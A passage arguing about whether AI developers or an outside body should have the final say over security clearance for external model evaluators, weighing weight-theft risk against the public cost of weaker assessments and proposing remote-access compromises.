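A developer could reply that it can't give up the final say over who enters a high-security site. Nobody could undo the theft of a model's weights, and the company would bear much of the loss, while an official at an outside body who wrongly approved someone might face little more than embarrassment. The company's security staff may also know about a current attack that they can't describe to that body. The body would become a target too, since a spy who passed its checks could gain access to several developers.

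These are good reasons for letting a developer block an evaluator's access immediately, but weaker reasons for letting it decide alone whether the block remains. An outside body, perhaps with help from a government's security services, could check criminal records, finances and foreign contacts at least as well as a company could. It could also compare the reasons several developers gave for rejecting the same person and, if each had evidence, learn more than any of them could alone.

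Even an honest developer would probably reject too many people, because it would suffer much of the harm from a theft but little of the harm from a weaker assessment. Suppose a theft would do 1,000 units of harm to the developer and the same to the public, while losing a strict evaluator would do 5 units of harm to the public and none to the developer. The developer would do best to reject anyone with the slightest chance of being a thief, while the public would prefer to reject only people for whom that chance was above 0.5%.

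If the developer and the outside body disagreed about an evaluator, that person wouldn't have to be shut out entirely. An evaluator whom the developer didn't trust near the weights could send test questions to the model from a locked-down computer elsewhere, while a colleague with fuller clearance examined the training systems. This would work for many tests of a model's behaviour, but poorly if the distrusted evaluator was the only person who could interpret the training records. The body would then have to decide whether the security risk justified losing that part of the assessment.
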